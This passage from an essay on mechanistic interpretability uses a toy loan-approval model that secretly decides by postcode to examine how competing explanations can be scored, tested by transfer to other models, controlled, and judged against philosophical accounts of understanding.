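If several explanations pass, researchers need other grounds for a choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a case in which two teams explained how a network does the same task and contradicted each other, though both accounts looked valid. They collect criteria from the philosophy of science and consider three especially important. A good explanation is simple. It is fruitful, meaning that it fits data nobody had when it was written. It is also hard to vary, so that any small change makes it worse on the measure

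log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

In the loan example, both terms are in bits. Suppose it takes 5 bits to name one item on the application form and specify which half of its values the model approves.

- The true rule fits all 100 decisions, so it scores 0 − 5 = −5.
- The income explanation also takes 5 bits. If a reader trusts it 90% of the time, the 10 exceptions and the 90 correct cases together cost about 47 bits, for a score of −52.
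- The list fits perfectly, but picking out 50 names from 100 takes at least 96 bits, so it scores −96. Writing down all the decisions one by one would take 100.

The list is almost a copy of the data. In the extreme case, a whole network can serve as its own explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this formally counts as an interpretation, though not a very useful one.

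Fruitfulness separates the explanations further. On 100 new applicants for whom postcode and income are independent, a reader who predicts decisions with the true rule has a total log loss of 0 bits, and a reader who guesses has a loss of 100 bits. A reader who uses the income explanation does worse than guessing, with a loss of 174 bits, because they are confident but wrong half the time.

The measure doesn't rule out the meaningless phrase. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 47 bits to encode, and if the recipient's decisions count as the phrase's predictions, the phrase fits perfectly. It therefore scores better than the income explanation, and it may be very hard to vary if changing any word stops it from working. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such a text at an earlier stage, by requiring an explanation to refer to real parts of the model, trace a chain of causes and be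 falsifiable. "Velvet ladder noon" contains no claim about loans, so no loan decision could prove it wrong.

### Why a failed transfer does not refute an explanation

A transfer test assumes that the recipient understands the explanation and can and will act on it. If the behavior doesn't appear, the explanation may still be correct, because one of these assumptions may be false.

Suppose the recipient's developer has trained it not to discriminate. If the recipient is told that the model approves postcodes that begin with 1, it ignores the rule and guesses, so it agrees with the model on about 50 applicants. If it is told that the model approves high incomes, it follows the rule and agrees on 90 of the original applicants. The test therefore ranks the false explanation, income, above the true one, postcode.

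A true explanation may also not be detailed enough to act on. Even if "It decides by postcode" is correct, a recipient can't tell from it which postcodes to approve.

Checking the recipient's comprehension before testing transfer, as with human learners, makes a failure to transfer more informative. The check should include a rule the recipient might find objectionable, because otherwise it would miss a refusal to follow such a rule.

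### A control for each gap

A good transfer score can be misleading in at least five ways, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible fault | Control | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Any similar text would have worked | Mismatched explanation | "Approves people under 40" should leave agreement near 50 |
| The text exploits a quirk of the recipient | Recipient from another family | The meaningless phrase stops working |
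| The named cause only accompanies the real one | Changed inputs | Vary income while the postcode stays fixed |
| The text changes other behavior too | Check for side effects | Compare interest rates and rejection letters |
| People would read the text differently | Human readers | Ask which applicants the text implies, before showing any decisions |

Side effects are easy to overlook because the score covers only the behavior in question. A recipient that learns about the postcode rule may infer that it is playing a prejudiced bank and start offering worse rates to people with foreign names, even if the target does not. Researchers cannot check every behavior, but they can compare the two systems on a fixed set of unrelated tasks and on behaviors that someone might associate with the explanation.

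Passing a test with other models doesn't replace testing with human readers, because machine-only synonyms and the number lists in subliminal learning both change models' behavior without giving a person any useful information.

Testing on changed inputs is usually the best way to start checking a claim about causes. In the loan example, it shows that the income explanation is wrong, even though that explanation passes on a fresh sample of applicants and can nearly pass a swap of internal states. It also requires no access to the network's internal states. Its weakness is that the analyst has to think of the rival cause, and one who doesn't suspect the postcode won't know to separate it from income.

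### Whether being able to use an explanation is enough

Whether someone now understands the model depends on what understanding is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls it a "protean concept". Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* sets out a view, going back to Aristotle, that people understand why something happened when they know its cause. By this standard, a loan officer who believes the income explanation does not understand the model, even if 90 of the officer's 100 predictions are correct.

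In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) argues that understanding requires a person to grasp a correct explanation, not just know it, and that grasping a property largely means being able to recognize instances of it. An officer could repeat that the model approves people from north of the river without knowing who lives there. A test that asks the officer to sort new applicants would detect this, so on Strevens's account it measures part of understanding.

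*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) distinguishes understanding itself from the signs of it. The signs include predicting new data, solving hard cases, answering what-if questions and giving a concise explanation in terms of principles. A transfer or prediction test can measure performance on the first three. The fourth is missing when a recipient copies the target but can't state the rule, as with the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves.

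There is a good case for treating a usable ability as enough. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, count an explanation as successful if it gives a person a picture of the system that further observations don't contradict. Faithfulness helps with this, but they don't consider it necessary. People routinely accept each other's explanations without any guarantee that they are correct. The results of Méloux and colleagues add a practical reason. If thousands of accounts of the process fit even a tiny network, insisting on the one true account may set a standard that nobody can meet. Méloux and colleagues also discuss asking only that explanations help people predict and control a model.

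How much this establishes depends on how thoroughly someone looks for contradictions. An officer who believes the income explanation and checks five more applicants from the same population has a 59% chance of seeing no exception. With 20 applicants, the chance is 12%. But if the officer checks only high earners from approved postcodes, the officer will keep the false belief indefinitely.

The first argument against treating a perfect score as proof of understanding is that the belief behind it may be true by luck. Suppose a colleague invents the postcode rule to sound well informed and happens to be right. The officer who believes it will predict every decision. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and most philosophers deny that a belief that is true by luck counts as knowledge. On that view, the officer predicts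 perfectly without understanding. Grimm also argues that understanding isn't transparent, so people can be wrong about whether they have it. This fits Hong and Roth's finding that explanations made people much more confident about GPT-4's answers but hardly more accurate.

The meaningless phrase is a more serious problem for the ability view. A recipient that copies every decision because of "velvet ladder noon" has the ability, but the phrase gives no reason for any of the decisions. Defenders of the view can reply that this ability is too narrow. The recipient might be unable to answer questions about what would happen if an applicant moved across the river, or which fact on the form matters most. But if it answered all such questions correctly, it would be hard to say what it still lacked, apart from the ability to pass on its knowledge.

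So the disagreement shrinks as the test covers a wider range of questions. Someone who can predict the effects of changing postcode, income and the format of the form knows most of what the causal view requires. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether beliefs that are correct by luck count as understanding, and whether the process matters when it doesn't affect behavior.

For most uses, it is reasonable to accept the ability to answer a stated range of questions correctly as enough understanding for that range. A regulator who wants to know whether postcodes decide loans can rely on an auditor who correctly predicts how the model's decisions respond to changes in postcode and income. The bank's engineers, who have to keep the model working when the city introduces four-digit postcodes, also need to know whether it reads the first digit or compares the whole number with 200.
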